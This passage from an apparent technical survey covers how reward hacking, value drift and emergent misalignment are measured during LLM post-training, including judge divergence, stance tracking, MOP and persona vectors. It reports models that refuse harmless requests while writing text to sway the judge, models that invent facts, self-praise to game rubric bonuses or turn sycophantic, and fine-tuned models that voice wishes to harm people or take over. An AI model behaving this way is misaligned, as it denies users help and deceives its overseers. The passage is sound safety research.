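A gold judge can also miss a decline in quality. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained small judges on the verdicts of gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, which also served as the gold judge. When the small judges gave a score directly, the results followed the familiar pattern, in which the proxy score approached its maximum while the gold score rose and then collapsed. Using larger judges only delayed the collapse.

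With judges that reasoned first, both scores kept rising, but the answers were useless. The researchers read about 100 answers from one trained Llama model with 8 billion parameters. In every one, the model refused a harmless request and added text designed to convince a judge that refusing was correct. The same model scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, as judged by GPT-4.1, ahead of much stronger models. Gao and colleagues had warned in 2022 that their formulas might stop holding once models could manipulate a reward model.

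The reasoning judges had learned by imitating the gold judge's reasoning. Judges trained without that imitation produced the usual divergence between proxy and gold scores, even though they agreed with the gold judge nearly as often. A proxy judge that learns from the gold judge may share its blind spots, and comparing their scores won't expose those. Matching scores therefore aren't evidence of quality, though a gap is still evidence of a problem. Switching to a different gold judge doesn't necessarily help, since the same model's answers also fooled GPT-4.1, although both judges come from OpenAI.

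Two judges can also share a rubric that leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with a strong proxy judge, whose scores stayed close to those of a three-judge panel throughout. Using the rubrics, the panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts. When the same three judges compared overall quality without rubrics, they preferred the original on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. About 90% of the rubrics' weight rewarded including something, and less than 9% rewarded being correct or leaving something out. Catching this problem requires at least one gold score from a judge that doesn't use the rubric.

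### Other measures of divergence

The proxy-gold gap mixes what the model could already do before training with what training changed. Several measures from 2026 try to isolate the change, and they differ mainly in what they divide by:

| Measure | Counts | As a share of |
|---|---|---|
| Overclaim fraction | Criteria that only the proxy judge accepts | All criteria |
| Exploitation rate | Newly accepted criteria that the whole gold panel rejects | All newly accepted criteria |
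| Newly rewarded failure rate | Reward hacking among answers whose reward rose | All answers whose reward rose |
| Capture index | The part of the proxy gain that the gold gain doesn't match | The proxy gain |

Mahmoud and colleagues' exploitation rate looks at criteria that the proxy judge accepts at one checkpoint but rejected at the previous one, 25 steps earlier. It is the share of these criteria that all three panel members reject, which makes it a conservative measure. With GPT-4o mini as the proxy judge, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. With the stronger gpt-oss-120b, it stayed between 15% and 28% and showed no upward trend.

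The rate can rise without an increase in mistakes. If 39 of 100 newly accepted criteria are wrong at first and 39 of 60 are wrong later, the rate rises from 39% to 65% only because there are fewer real improvements. But HealthBench scores confirmed that the medical model had got worse. Its score peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning*, introduced the newly rewarded failure rate for models that answer questions about images. For each prompt, they compare the answer of the model after reinforcement learning, $y_{\text{RL}}$, with that of the SFT model it started from, $y_{\text{SFT}}$:

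$$\text{NRFR} = P\big(\text{the gold judge labels } y_{\text{RL}} \text{ as hacking} \;\big|\; r(x,y_{\text{RL}}) > r(x,y_{\text{SFT}})\big)$$

Yao and colleagues compare the newly rewarded failure rate, which is the share of hacking among answers whose reward rose, with the ordinary hacking rate, which covers all answers. Suppose 426 of 1,000 answers show hacking, a rate of 42.6%. If the reward rose on 600 prompts and 300 of those answers show hacking, the newly rewarded failure rate is 50%, so hacking is more common where the reward increased. They found this pattern with several rewards and model sizes, and conclude that reinforcement learning actively creates failures. The measure doesn't quite establish that, because it doesn't check whether the SFT model's answer already showed hacking. Some of the "new" failures may be old ones that now receive a higher reward.

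The main task was to answer harmless questions and refuse risky ones. A reward that checked only the form of the answer, and in practice favored refusals, led to a hacking rate of 42.6% for a model with 2 billion parameters and 18.3% for one with 32 billion. The larger model still did worse than its SFT version on 54.9% of prompts. A reward that also checked for keywords from a reference answer reduced that share to 26.4%. The gold judge was a larger model from the same Qwen3-VL family as the trained models, so it may share some of their errors.

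The capture index works even when the gold score never falls. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, put both scores on a standard scale and define it as

$$\text{CI} = 1 - \frac{\Delta z_{\text{gold}}}{\Delta z_{\text{proxy}}}$$

where $\Delta z$ is the change in a score since training began. If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.18, the index is 0.41. Above 1, the gold score has fallen below its starting point.

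Across four combinations of small language models and reward models, the index ended between 0.41 and 0.66. The gold score leveled off but fell no more than 0.10 standard deviations from its peak, which Wang, Du and colleagues attribute to the KL penalty. A developer looking only for a decline would have found almost nothing wrong. Yet models trained with a Llama-based reward model left 67% and 98% of factual questions unanswered, compared with 10% and 21% before reinforcement learning. Models trained with a Qwen-based reward model invented details about nonexistent studies, laws and companies in 97% to 100% of tests, though they had done so in 83% and 95% before training.

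The index can't show why the gains don't match. Under Gao and colleagues' model of independent noise with equal variance, the gold gain is half the proxy gain, or about 71% of it once both scores are standardized. The index would then be about 0.29 even if the reward model had no exploitable flaw. The index is most useful for comparing runs that use the same two scores.

All of these measures depend on how good the gold score is. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, avoided part of that problem by deliberately adding a flaw to a judge's score, a bonus of 0.5 whenever an answer had a certain feature, such as praise for itself. The gap between the average scores with and without the bonus is exactly half the share of answers with the feature. They dated the start of hacking to the first training step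 at which both the gap and the feature's frequency among high-scoring answers passed set thresholds.

Hacking began in six of eight runs, between steps 68 and 478. It started earlier when the feature already tended to occur in good answers, because training then reinforced both together. It never appeared in the other two runs, so a model won't necessarily learn to exploit a flaw in the judge within a given run.

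In one run, the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on a strict test of following instructions to 23.7%, compared with 33.3% after training without a bonus. But the self-praising model scored higher on Arena-Hard, with 10.5 against 8.5. The difference is small, but a developer who compared the finished models only on Arena-Hard would have chosen the self-praising one.

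## Tracking the values a model expresses during training

Proxy and gold scores rate answers as better or worse. On a contested question, such as whether a country should admit more immigrants, two equally well-written answers can take opposite sides. A model's stances can therefore change during training while its quality scores stay level. Bhatia and colleagues call this value drift. They measured it by asking a model the same questions at every saved checkpoint, through SFT and then preference training.

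### From answers to stances

The questions come from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from people in 75 countries. Many of its 8,100 prompts are statements or requests for facts. GPT-4o rewrote the statements as questions, and a clustering algorithm grouped all the prompts by meaning into 22 topics. The researchers kept 11 topics on which people's values clearly differ, including abortion, immigration, the death penalty and religion. GPT-4o then filtered out questions without several defensible sides, and the researchers randomly selected 50 per topic, for a total of 550.

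At each checkpoint the model writes five answers to every question, each at most 256 tokens long. GPT-4o reads the question, the answer and the name of the topic, and classifies the answer as support, neutral or oppose. The measure uses the probabilities GPT-4o gives the three options, so one answer can count as 0.7 support and 0.3 neutral. For a topic $T$ with questions $\mathcal{X}_T$, the model $\pi_t$ at checkpoint $t$ has this average for each stance $s$:

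$$v_t(T)_s = \mathbb{E}_{x \in \mathcal{X}_T,\; y \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x)}\big[p(s \mid x, y, T)\big]$$

Two numbers summarize how the average moves between a starting checkpoint $t$ and a final one $t'$. Drift magnitude is the net change, and drift time is the share of the training steps that the change took:

$$M_s(t,t') = v_{t'}(T)_s - v_t(T)_s, \qquad \eta_s(t,t') = \frac{\eta^{\text{ext}}}{\eta^{\text{total}}}$$

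Here $\eta^{\text{total}}$ is the number of steps between the two checkpoints. $\eta^{\text{ext}}$ is the number of steps until the average first comes within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest point in the run. Suppose the neutral stance on some topic develops like this:

| Training step | 0 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average for neutral | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.66 |

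The drift magnitude is 0.66 − 0.30 = 0.36. If the confidence interval around the peak is 0.70 ± 0.05, the model's stance first enters it at step 1,000, and the drift time is 1,000/2,000 = 0.5. Fewer questions might widen the interval to ± 0.09, which would include the value at step 500 and reduce the drift time to 0.25, even though the model behaved the same way. A noisier test therefore makes drift look faster. Drift magnitude can also mislead, because a stance that rises by 0.4 and then returns to its starting value has a magnitude of zero.

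Testing each checkpoint requires 2,750 new answers and as many GPT-4o judgments, and Bhatia and colleagues limited the test to 550 questions because of the cost. They checked 100 of the judgments by hand and found them consistent with their own. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the same label as GPT-4o on 93.4% of 25,000 answers, so the results don't depend much on which of the two models assigns the labels. The two models could still share a bias, as judge models often do.

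### What supervised fine-tuning changes

Bhatia and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, two from the Llama 3 family and two from Qwen3. They trained each model separately on WildChat, which consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and on Alpaca, which consists of synthetic instructions and answers.

Training on WildChat made all four models more neutral on all 11 topics. For the smallest, Llama 3 3B, the neutral average rose by 0.14 on racism, 0.38 on immigration and 0.73 on abortion. Training on Alpaca had a smaller effect, mostly towards support. On immigration, it raised Llama 3 3B's support average by 0.15 and its neutral average by only 0.01. The datasets differ in the same way, although neither was designed to teach opinions. In WildChat, GPT-3.5 often declined to take sides, while 67% of Alpaca's examples express support.

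The drift time on immigration was 0.09, as it was for 31 of the 33 combinations of topic and stance in that WildChat run. This is the smallest value the measurements allow. The researchers saved a checkpoint every 500 steps, so 0.09 means that the change was complete by the first checkpoint, when the model had trained on 64,000 examples. The change was early, but it could have taken 50 steps or 500.

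It is also less clear that the models' values changed. SFT turns a base model into an assistant, so nearly everything about its answers changes in the first few hundred steps. GPT-4o was instructed to count an answer as neutral if it avoids expressing a stance. A model that has learned to say it has no personal opinions therefore scores the same as one that weighs both sides and finds them equal. The WildChat models may mainly have learned GPT-3.5's way of avoiding questions.

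### Preference training on ordinary data

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the fine-tuned models with PPO, DPO and SimPO. They used two public preference datasets, UltraFeedback and Anthropic's data on helpfulness and harmlessness, and they conclude that preference training causes minimal to no value drift. Their figures for Llama 3 3B don't fully support this. The table shows how the neutral average changed when the model went through SFT on WildChat, and then how each method changed it further with UltraFeedback:

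| Topic | SFT | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.73 | −0.05 | −0.13 | −0.10 |
| Immigration | +0.38 | −0.10 | −0.12 | −0.17 |
| Climate change | +0.25 | −0.18 | −0.10 | −0.24 |

The conclusion holds for abortion, where no method undid more than about a sixth of the shift from SFT. On climate change, SimPO undid almost all of the SFT shift and PPO undid about 70%. SimPO also raised the support average on climate change by 0.27, more than any shift SFT on Alpaca caused in this model.

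The largest shifts are unlikely to be due to chance. If the standard deviation between questions is 0.35, an average over 50 questions has a 95% interval of about ± 0.10, and the difference between two such averages has an interval of at most ± 0.14. A single shift of 0.05 or 0.10 could be noise, but all nine changes in the preference stage were towards fewer neutral answers. Bhatia and colleagues describe DPO as causing slightly more change than the other two methods, but the absolute shifts, summed over all three topics and stances, are 0.71 for DPO, 0.71 for PPO and 1.11 for SimPO.

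The drift times in this stage were mostly between 0.14 and 0.42, which they read as a sign that any change happens early. But when a stance hardly moves, chance largely determines its highest or lowest point and when the model reaches it. For example, the longest drift time, 0.84, was for a shift of only −0.03.

### The value gap

To explain why preference training changed stances so little, Bhatia and colleagues point to the pairs. If the chosen and rejected answers take the same side, the pair can't teach the model to change sides. They call the difference in stance between the two answers the value gap, and measure it as the Euclidean distance between their stance probabilities:

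$$\text{gap}(x, y_c, y_r) = \sqrt{\sum_{s} \big(p(s \mid x, y_c, T) - p(s \mid x, y_r, T)\big)^2}$$

If the chosen answer scores 0.80 support, 0.15 neutral and 0.05 oppose, and the rejected one scores 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, the gap is 0.12. The largest possible gap, between full support and full opposition, is 1.41. In both public datasets, most pairs had a gap close to zero, and the two answers often differed only in style or tone.

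To test the explanation, they built 9,453 pairs with a large gap. They took prompts on the 11 topics from the two public datasets and had Qwen2.5-72B write one answer supporting a value and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supporting answer was always the chosen one, and in the other version it was always the rejected one. The table compares the change in Llama 3 3B's support average after training on UltraFeedback (first figure) and on the synthetic pairs with support chosen (second figure):

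| Method | Abortion | Immigration | Climate change |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.05 / −0.01 | 0.11 / 0.00 | 0.20 / 0.05 |
| DPO | 0.07 / 0.84 | 0.02 / 0.53 | 0.01 / 0.44 |
| SimPO | 0.11 / 0.43 | 0.18 / 0.15 | 0.27 / 0.24 |

A small value gap between paired responses explains very well why stances stay put under DPO, but it can't be the general reason. With DPO, UltraFeedback pairs, which differed mainly in style, left support almost unchanged, while synthetic pairs with opposed stances moved it by 0.44 or more. With PPO, the UltraFeedback pairs moved support further than the synthetic ones on all three topics, and with SimPO they did so on two. Part of the difference may come from the length of training, since three passes over UltraFeedback take about 5,700 steps and three over the synthetic pairs take only about 890.

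The synthetic data differ from UltraFeedback in topic as well as in the gap. Every synthetic pair is about one of the tested topics, while UltraFeedback covers all kinds of requests. Training on the same 9,453 prompts with their original answers would separate the effect of the topics from that of the gap.

### Why the methods diverged

On the synthetic pairs, DPO changed stances most, SimPO less and PPO hardly at all. Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL penalty, and in support they report that PPO moved the model further when they weakened the penalty. They suspected that SimPO's drift was modest because of its target margin, a fixed amount by which the chosen answer's reward must exceed the rejected one's. But varying the margin made little difference, so the modest drift needs another explanation.

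The learning rate is an obvious possible explanation for the difference between the methods. The paper's appendix lists a rate of $10^{-5}$ for DPO and $5 \times 10^{-7}$ for both PPO and SimPO, so DPO's was twenty times as high. These settings follow common recommendations for each method, so the comparison is a fair test of what developers typically run, but it doesn't establish that the objectives themselves cause the difference.

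PPO's stability also did not extend to models that had gone through SFT on Alpaca. When the chosen answers were the opposing ones, PPO raised the average for opposition by 0.16 to 0.54, depending on the topic, and by more than DPO did on eight of the 11 topics. It isn't certain which model these figures describe, because the study prints the same 198 drift magnitudes, covering every topic and method, for both Llama 3 3B and Qwen3 4B, and two different models would not produce identical results.

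According to Bhatia and colleagues, DPO strengthens stances the model already leans towards and only partly shifts it towards others. On immigration, DPO raised support by 0.53 when the chosen responses expressed support, and raised opposition by 0.46 when they expressed opposition, without making opposition the most common stance. On abortion, however, it raised opposition by 0.90. Average opposition can't exceed 1, so it must have risen from 0.10 or less to 0.90 or more, which is more than a partial shift. Opposition to the death penalty rose by 0.81.

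They explain the pattern by saying that DPO's gradient is strongest when the model already gives the chosen answer a high probability. But before the first update, the loss gives every pair the same weight, however likely its answers are, because every margin is zero. A starting preference matters because the ideal solution multiplies the probabilities the model starts with. Suppose a model begins with 30% support, 65% neutral and 5% oppose, and training makes one stance ten times as likely relative to the other two. Training toward support would raise it to 81%, while training toward opposition would raise it to only 34%. With a large enough factor, even a rare stance becomes dominant, as opposition did on abortion.

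### The role of β in DPO

That factor depends on $\beta$. By the formula behind Chen and colleagues' idealized ranking accuracy, if 80% of raters prefer the chosen answer, the factor is 16 when $\beta$ is 0.5 and about a million when $\beta$ is 0.1. A smaller $\beta$ should therefore let the model drift further from the reference model.

Bhatia and colleagues describe $\beta$ in the usual way for PPO, but they state the opposite for DPO, that a smaller $\beta$ keeps the model closer to the reference model and reduces drift. They report that an ablation confirms this. The ablation covers one Llama model and three topics and tracks only the share of supporting answers.

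Their statement could hold for a short training run. The gradient on each pair includes $\beta$ as a factor, so with plain gradient descent a smaller $\beta$ slows the first steps. Adam, the optimizer they used for SFT and PPO, rescales each update and largely cancels such a constant factor. In their study of over-optimization in DPO and related methods, Rafailov and colleagues also treat a low $\beta$ as a loose constraint, consistent with the formula. A developer who wants to limit value drift should therefore raise $\beta$, then check how the stances change at a few checkpoints.

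### What a stance leaves out

This measure still uses only the model's answers, so it can show when a change happened but not what changed inside the network. A stance is also a rough sign of a value. Bhatia and colleagues point out that someone may oppose an immigration policy for economic or cultural reasons, and the measure doesn't distinguish between them. The 256-token limit could add to the problem, because an answer that argues for one side and then the other may be cut off before it reaches the second.

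The wording of a topic also affects the results. For the topic of family, the supporting answers in the synthetic data favored inclusive and non-traditional relationships, and the opposing ones favored traditional families. But GPT-4o judged whether an answer supported "family and relationship values", which a defense of traditional families also does. When the opposing answers were the chosen ones, DPO raised average opposition by 0.20 and average support by 0.18. The model may have learned one consistent position that GPT-4o counted partly as support and partly as opposition.

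The 11 topics have a regional slant too. Most PRISM participants were fluent English speakers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Europe. For example, a model could change its position on indigenous land rights without affecting these scores.

### SFT-only and production versions of Gemini

In 2026 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for much larger models. The researchers took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been through pre-training and fine-tuned them on Gemini's usual SFT data. They then compared these with the production models, which had also been through the later stages, such as reinforcement learning. The comparison covered four areas:

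- In single-prompt alignment dilemmas, a judge model decided how often the model made the wrong choice and how often it recognized the test.
- Safety tests measured refusals of harmless prompts that look harmful, and unsafe answers to harmful ones.
- In a programming task, the model had to speed up an algorithm, and a judge model looked for cheating.
- On 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of the free tier of AI Studio, judge models looked for several unwanted behaviors.

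The two versions had very similar scores throughout, which surprised the team. They concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties come from pre-training and SFT together, and they plan to intervene at the SFT stage in future. They described the work as an informal update, declined to extend the claim to other model families, and warned that it may not hold for later versions of Gemini.

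Similar scores are weaker evidence when the judges make many mistakes, and the team says that many of the flags on user prompts are probably false. Suppose a judge flags 4% of one model's answers and 5% of the other's, and 3.8 percentage points of each figure are false alarms. The true rates are then 0.2% and 1.2%, a sixfold difference. The experiment also can't show where the behavior in the SFT data came from. If earlier models trained with reinforcement learning wrote some of the examples, SFT would pass on effects of that training.

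### Evidence that later stages matter

OLMo 3 is the clearest contrary case. In *Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, Sun, Conmy and Engels found that the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model's safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. *Where do LLM values come from*, which appears to be a longer account of the same work, describes the method.

The test has 43,960 prompts, each of which sets two values against each other without naming them. A judge model compares each answer with examples and grades how strongly it favors each value, from 0 to 6. The value with the higher grade wins, and a Bradley-Terry model turns the wins into a ranking of 265 values. The ranking changed most during the second round of SFT and DPO, less during the first round of SFT, and least during reinforcement learning. The researchers suspect reinforcement learning had little effect because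 it rewarded only answers a program could check.

After DPO, values such as "luxury" and "sexual freedom & pleasure" moved up, and others such as "trauma responsiveness" moved down. An OLMo 3 model of the same size also became more than twice as likely to agree sycophantically with users during DPO. Developers who assumed that SFT had settled the model's values would have missed both changes.

The results don't directly contradict those of Bhatia and colleagues. A model can stay neutral on abortion and still become more willing to comply with risky requests, and much of what the OLMo test detects is that willingness. For many of the 265 values, the answers that most strongly favor them are refusals, so a model that refuses less often scores lower on all of these values at once. The researchers also built a version of the test without refusals, and the values still tended to move together,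 though less so, which suggests a broader shift in caution.

Another experiment with OLMo supports the idea that the starting point matters. The researchers ran DPO on 16,000 of the original pairs and then on the same pairs with the labels swapped. Swapping the labels doesn't change the value gap, because the gap is a distance. But the swapped pairs changed the SFT model's values more than the original pairs did, pushing it further towards the caution it already had.

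### How training on one value changes others

Training a model to be more empathetic may also change its other behavior. In *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behavior*, Arora, Schluter and colleagues found that training a model on one value can change its behavior on others, and that training on some values makes it more sycophantic. A test that covers only the intended value, or only 11 fixed topics, can miss such changes, but testing everything at every checkpoint takes a lot of compute.

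In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (October 2026), Liu, Bhatia and colleagues tried to predict the side effects before training. They took 66 values from Anthropic's published constitution for its models. For 49 of them, they could collect 4,000 preference pairs with a clear value gap, and they ran DPO on each set separately. They repeated this with four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters, and did the same with SFT on synthetic examples. They then tested each trained model on scenarios in which two values favor different actions.

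The effect of training on value $v_1$ on another value $v_2$ is

$$G(v_1, v_2) = \begin{cases} \dfrac{a' - a}{1 - a} & \text{if } a' \ge a \\[2mm] \dfrac{a' - a}{a} & \text{if } a' < a \end{cases}$$

where $a$ is the model's average score for following $v_2$ before training on $v_1$, and $a'$ is the score afterwards. If the score rises from 0.40 to 0.55, training has closed a quarter of the remaining distance to 1, and $G$ is 0.25. If it falls to 0.30, the model has lost a quarter of what it had, and $G$ is −0.25.

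The similarity between two values' descriptions barely predicted how much training on one would change the other, with a rank correlation of 0.05. The best predictor, which compared the network's activations when it followed each value with those when it went against it, reached 0.45. The highest correlation a similarity measure could achieve is about 0.89, because it gives the same score in both directions, while training on honesty may affect tact differently from how training on tact affects honesty. A correlation of 0.45 is high enough to help choose which other values to test, but many individual predictions will be wrong.

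The same similarities helped predict how firmly a model holds to several values at once. Liu, Bhatia and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B on 64 random sets of six values, then added a message to the conversation that violated those values, as if the model had written it. Models trained on more similar values were more likely to return to them in their next answer, with a correlation of 0.43. Judging similarity by the descriptions instead gave a correlation of 0.12, which could easily have been chance.

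A developer who already has the training data can use it to predict how a model's values will change, without training the model. For OLMo's DPO stage, Sun and colleagues did this by comparing the activations for chosen and rejected answers. Their predictions had a correlation of 0.741 with the actual changes in the value ranking. *Where do LLM values come from* reports that 1% of a dataset is enough for a stable prediction. But it calls the overall results "somewhat inconclusive", partly because a change in how often the model refuses explains much of what the method predicts.

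One of the method's failures was on the harmlessness part of Anthropic's preference data. The chosen answers there are safer than the rejected ones, so the method predicted that DPO on these pairs would make OLMo safer, but the training made it less safe. Even the chosen answers were much less safe than what OLMo would have written itself, and training made it more likely to write answers like them. The value gap has the same limitation, because it compares the two answers in a pair with each other but not with the model's own.

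## Signals from inside the network

Stance scores and gold scores can change only after a model's answers have changed. If activations or gradients change sooner, tracking them would warn a developer earlier. How early an internal signal seems also depends on which test of the model's answers it is compared with. Suppose the share of harmful answers rises from zero by one percentage point every 10 training steps, and an internal signal crosses its threshold at step 40. The signal comes 20 steps before a test that reacts when 6% of answers are harmful, but 20 steps after a test that reacts at 2%.

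### Outliers in a reward model's representation

The Mahalanobis Outlier Probability (MOP) uses the internals of a reward model to look for reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, designed it for a special reward model called InfoRM. InfoRM compresses a prompt and answer into a vector $s$ of 128 or 256 numbers, and a small network computes the reward from $s$ alone. Training maximizes

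$$\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big) \;-\; \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_c,\, y_r\}} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(s \mid x,y)\,\|\,\mathcal{N}(0, I)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley-Terry objective. The second pulls the distribution of $s$ for every answer towards the same standard normal distribution. If all these distributions matched it exactly, $s$ would contain no information about the answer. InfoRM therefore tends to keep only details that help predict which answer people chose. The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the second term.

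Computing MOP takes four steps:

1. The SFT model and the current model answer a set of prompts, and InfoRM computes $s$ for every answer.
2. The mean $\mu$ and covariance matrix $\Sigma$ of the SFT vectors describe where ordinary answers lie. The squared Mahalanobis distance of a new answer is $d^2 = (s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$.
3. If the SFT vectors follow a normal distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as $s$ has numbers. This gives the probability $p$ that an ordinary SFT answer would lie at least as far out.
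4. MOP is the share of the current model's answers for which $p$ is below 0.01.

Suppose $s$ has only two numbers, which vary independently around 0 in the SFT answers, with standard deviations of 1 and 0.2. The squared distance is $(2/1)^2 = 4$ for an answer at (2, 0) and $(1/0.2)^2 = 25$ for an answer at (0, 1). In two dimensions $p = e^{-d^2/2}$, which is 0.14 for the first answer and about 0.000004 for the second. Only the second is an outlier, even though it is closer to the mean in ordinary distance, because SFT answers hardly vary in that direction.

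About 1% of ordinary SFT answers, or 5 in every 500, fall below the threshold by chance. If 60 of the current model's 500 answers fall below it, MOP is 12%, and chance explains about one percentage point of that. A MOP of 2% means much less, because 10 or more outliers in 500 would occur by chance about 3% of the time. A developer who drew fresh samples at 20 checkpoints would have nearly a 50% chance of seeing such a reading at least once.

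The 1% figure holds only if the SFT vectors are normally distributed. Miao and colleagues discard SFT answers with extreme vectors to bring the distribution closer to normal, but this tends to shrink the estimated variances. If the variances came out 10% too small in 128 dimensions, about 8% of ordinary answers would count as outliers. Developers can check the actual rate by computing MOP for a separate set of SFT answers.

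### What the outliers reveal

To test MOP, Miao and colleagues trained four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters using PPO. GPT-4 labeled an answer as reward hacking if it was severely repetitive, overcautious or off topic. On all 15 datasets and for all four models, these answers lay much further from the SFT answers than the rest. The researchers also plotted MOP during training, for all four models on three datasets and for Llama 2 7B on all 15. When they used an ordinary reward model for the reward and InfoRM only for measurement, MOP stayed low at first and then rose sharply.

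The paper notes that the rise in MOP coincided with the appearance of outliers, but this had to happen because MOP counts outliers. The better evidence is that the models' win rate against the SFT model, as judged by GPT-4, also fell late in training. The paper doesn't measure whether MOP or the win rate changed first, so the curves don't establish that MOP gives an earlier warning.

They also used MOP to decide when to stop a run. For Llama 2 7B with the ordinary reward model, stopping early gave a higher win rate than completing the run, with or without a KL penalty. GPT-4 was again the judge, on two sets of prompts. MOP therefore rose soon enough for early stopping to prevent some of the damage. However, a developer who measured win rates at the same checkpoints might have stopped just as early.

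MOP detects answers that differ from the SFT model's, whether or not they are bad. In these experiments, the acceptable answers stayed close to the SFT answers, but if training taught a model something new, such as working through a problem at length, good answers could become outliers too. MOP might not detect an invented fact in an otherwise ordinary answer, and GPT-4's three criteria wouldn't have caught it either. The method also depends on InfoRM's compression. In an ordinary reward model's representation, outliers didn't reliably correspond to reward hacking.

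Miao and colleagues then used the same distance in training, subtracting a multiple of $d$ from each answer's reward. MOP stayed low, but the model had been trained to keep it low, so showing that the penalty improves answers requires another measure. GPT-4 compared Llama 2 models trained with InfoRM, with and without the penalty. On prompts about harmlessness, the model with the penalty won 39.2% of comparisons and lost 16.3%. On AlpacaFarm the two models were nearly even, with 28.6% wins and 27.6% losses for the one with the penalty.

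### Persona vectors

MOP doesn't identify what has changed about the answers. In 2025 Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which measure a named trait such as sycophancy in the language model's own activations. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* explains, an automatic procedure needs only a description of the trait in ordinary language. It collects activations from answers that show the trait and from answers that don't, and subtracts one average from the other:

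$$v = \bar h^{+} - \bar h^{-}, \qquad \Delta s_k = \big(\bar h_k - \bar h_0\big) \cdot \frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

The first formula gives the persona vector. The second measures how far fine-tuning has moved the model along that vector. Here $\bar h_0$ is the average activation on a fixed set of prompts before training, and $\bar h_k$ is the average on the same prompts at checkpoint $k$.

For example, suppose the persona vector, scaled to length 1, is (0.6, 0.8). If the average activation moves from (1, 2) to (2, 3), the change is (1, 1) and the movement along the vector is 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. A change of (4, −3) is more than three times as large, but the movement along the vector is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. If the vector captures its trait correctly, this measurement therefore leaves out changes that don't involve the trait.

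The measure works as a warning only if movement along the vector predicts later behavior. Researchers have tested this mostly on models that go dramatically wrong.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on examples of code with hidden security flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions, and some expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world. The researchers called this emergent misalignment, meaning that narrow training produces broad bad behavior. It is a useful test for internal measures because the training data contains no mention of the behavior that later appears.

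The usual test asks the model a few open questions many times, and a judge model scores the answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the eight questions featured in the original study were selected because they had already produced interesting behavior. The rate of misaligned answers was 20% on those eight questions but 6% on 48 questions chosen in advance.

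Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code and tested them with 240 prompts. GPT-4o became misaligned, but only two of the open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters, did so in both of their training runs. Misalignment appeared late. At the last checkpoint before it became statistically detectable, the affected models had already learned 93% of the coding task on average. A measure of progress on the task would therefore have leveled off before misalignment appeared.

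Arnold and Lörch examined the order in which kinds of behavior change during such training. They borrowed the idea of an order parameter from physics, a quantity that shows which phase a material is in. Magnetization, for example, shows whether iron is magnetic. According to Schreiber and Goldstein, Arnold and Lörch found that alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift in behavior and degraded last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

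This sequence makes an early signal harder to find. A measure that responds to any large change in the model may well rise before misalignment appears, but if most of the change is in style, it could rise just as early in a run that never becomes misaligned.

### Gradient norms and changes of direction

The gradient norm is already in the training log, so a spike that reliably came before misalignment would provide a warning without extra measurement. In 2025 Turner and colleagues reported that misalignment appeared abruptly, with a spike in the gradient norm and a sudden change in the direction the trained parameters were moving. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tried to reproduce these signs in *An Emergent Mirage*.

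They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. Like most studies of emergent misalignment, theirs used LoRA, a cheap form of fine-tuning that freezes the original parameters and trains a small addition called an adapter. To find changes of direction, they compared the adapter's parameters $v_t$ at step $t$ with those five steps earlier and five steps later:

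$$c_t = \cos\big(v_{t-5} - v_t,\; v_{t+5} - v_t\big)$$

The result is −1 if the adapter keeps moving in a straight line, 0 if it turns at a right angle, and 1 if it reverses.

The risky advice produced emergent misalignment, but the internal signs didn't reliably accompany it. The gradient norm had no clear spike within a phase except one near step 200, which Rao and colleagues regard as spurious. It was also lower during the safe phase, which suggests it partly reflects the current training data. The adapter changed direction sharply near step 200 of the first phase, but they saw no link between this change and the rate of misaligned answers. In the later phases, the adapter's direction fluctuated whether the model was becoming more or less aligned.

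The failed replication is also limited, because it covers one model and compares the changes of direction in a very small adapter with misalignment scores from a run with a larger adapter. Even so, a developer shouldn't stop a run because of a spike whose connection to behavior did not appear in such a similar experiment.

Rao and colleagues also found that a superficial property of the data, answer length, could distort the behavioral results. At first, about 40 examples of safe advice seemed to remove the model's misalignment, and further training on risky advice didn't bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, training on risky advice could misalign the model again.

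### Seven traits at every checkpoint

*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) tested whether activations give an early warning of misalignment. It used seven traits: honesty, helpfulness, harmlessness, power-seeking, corrigibility (willingness to accept correction), sycophancy and confidence.

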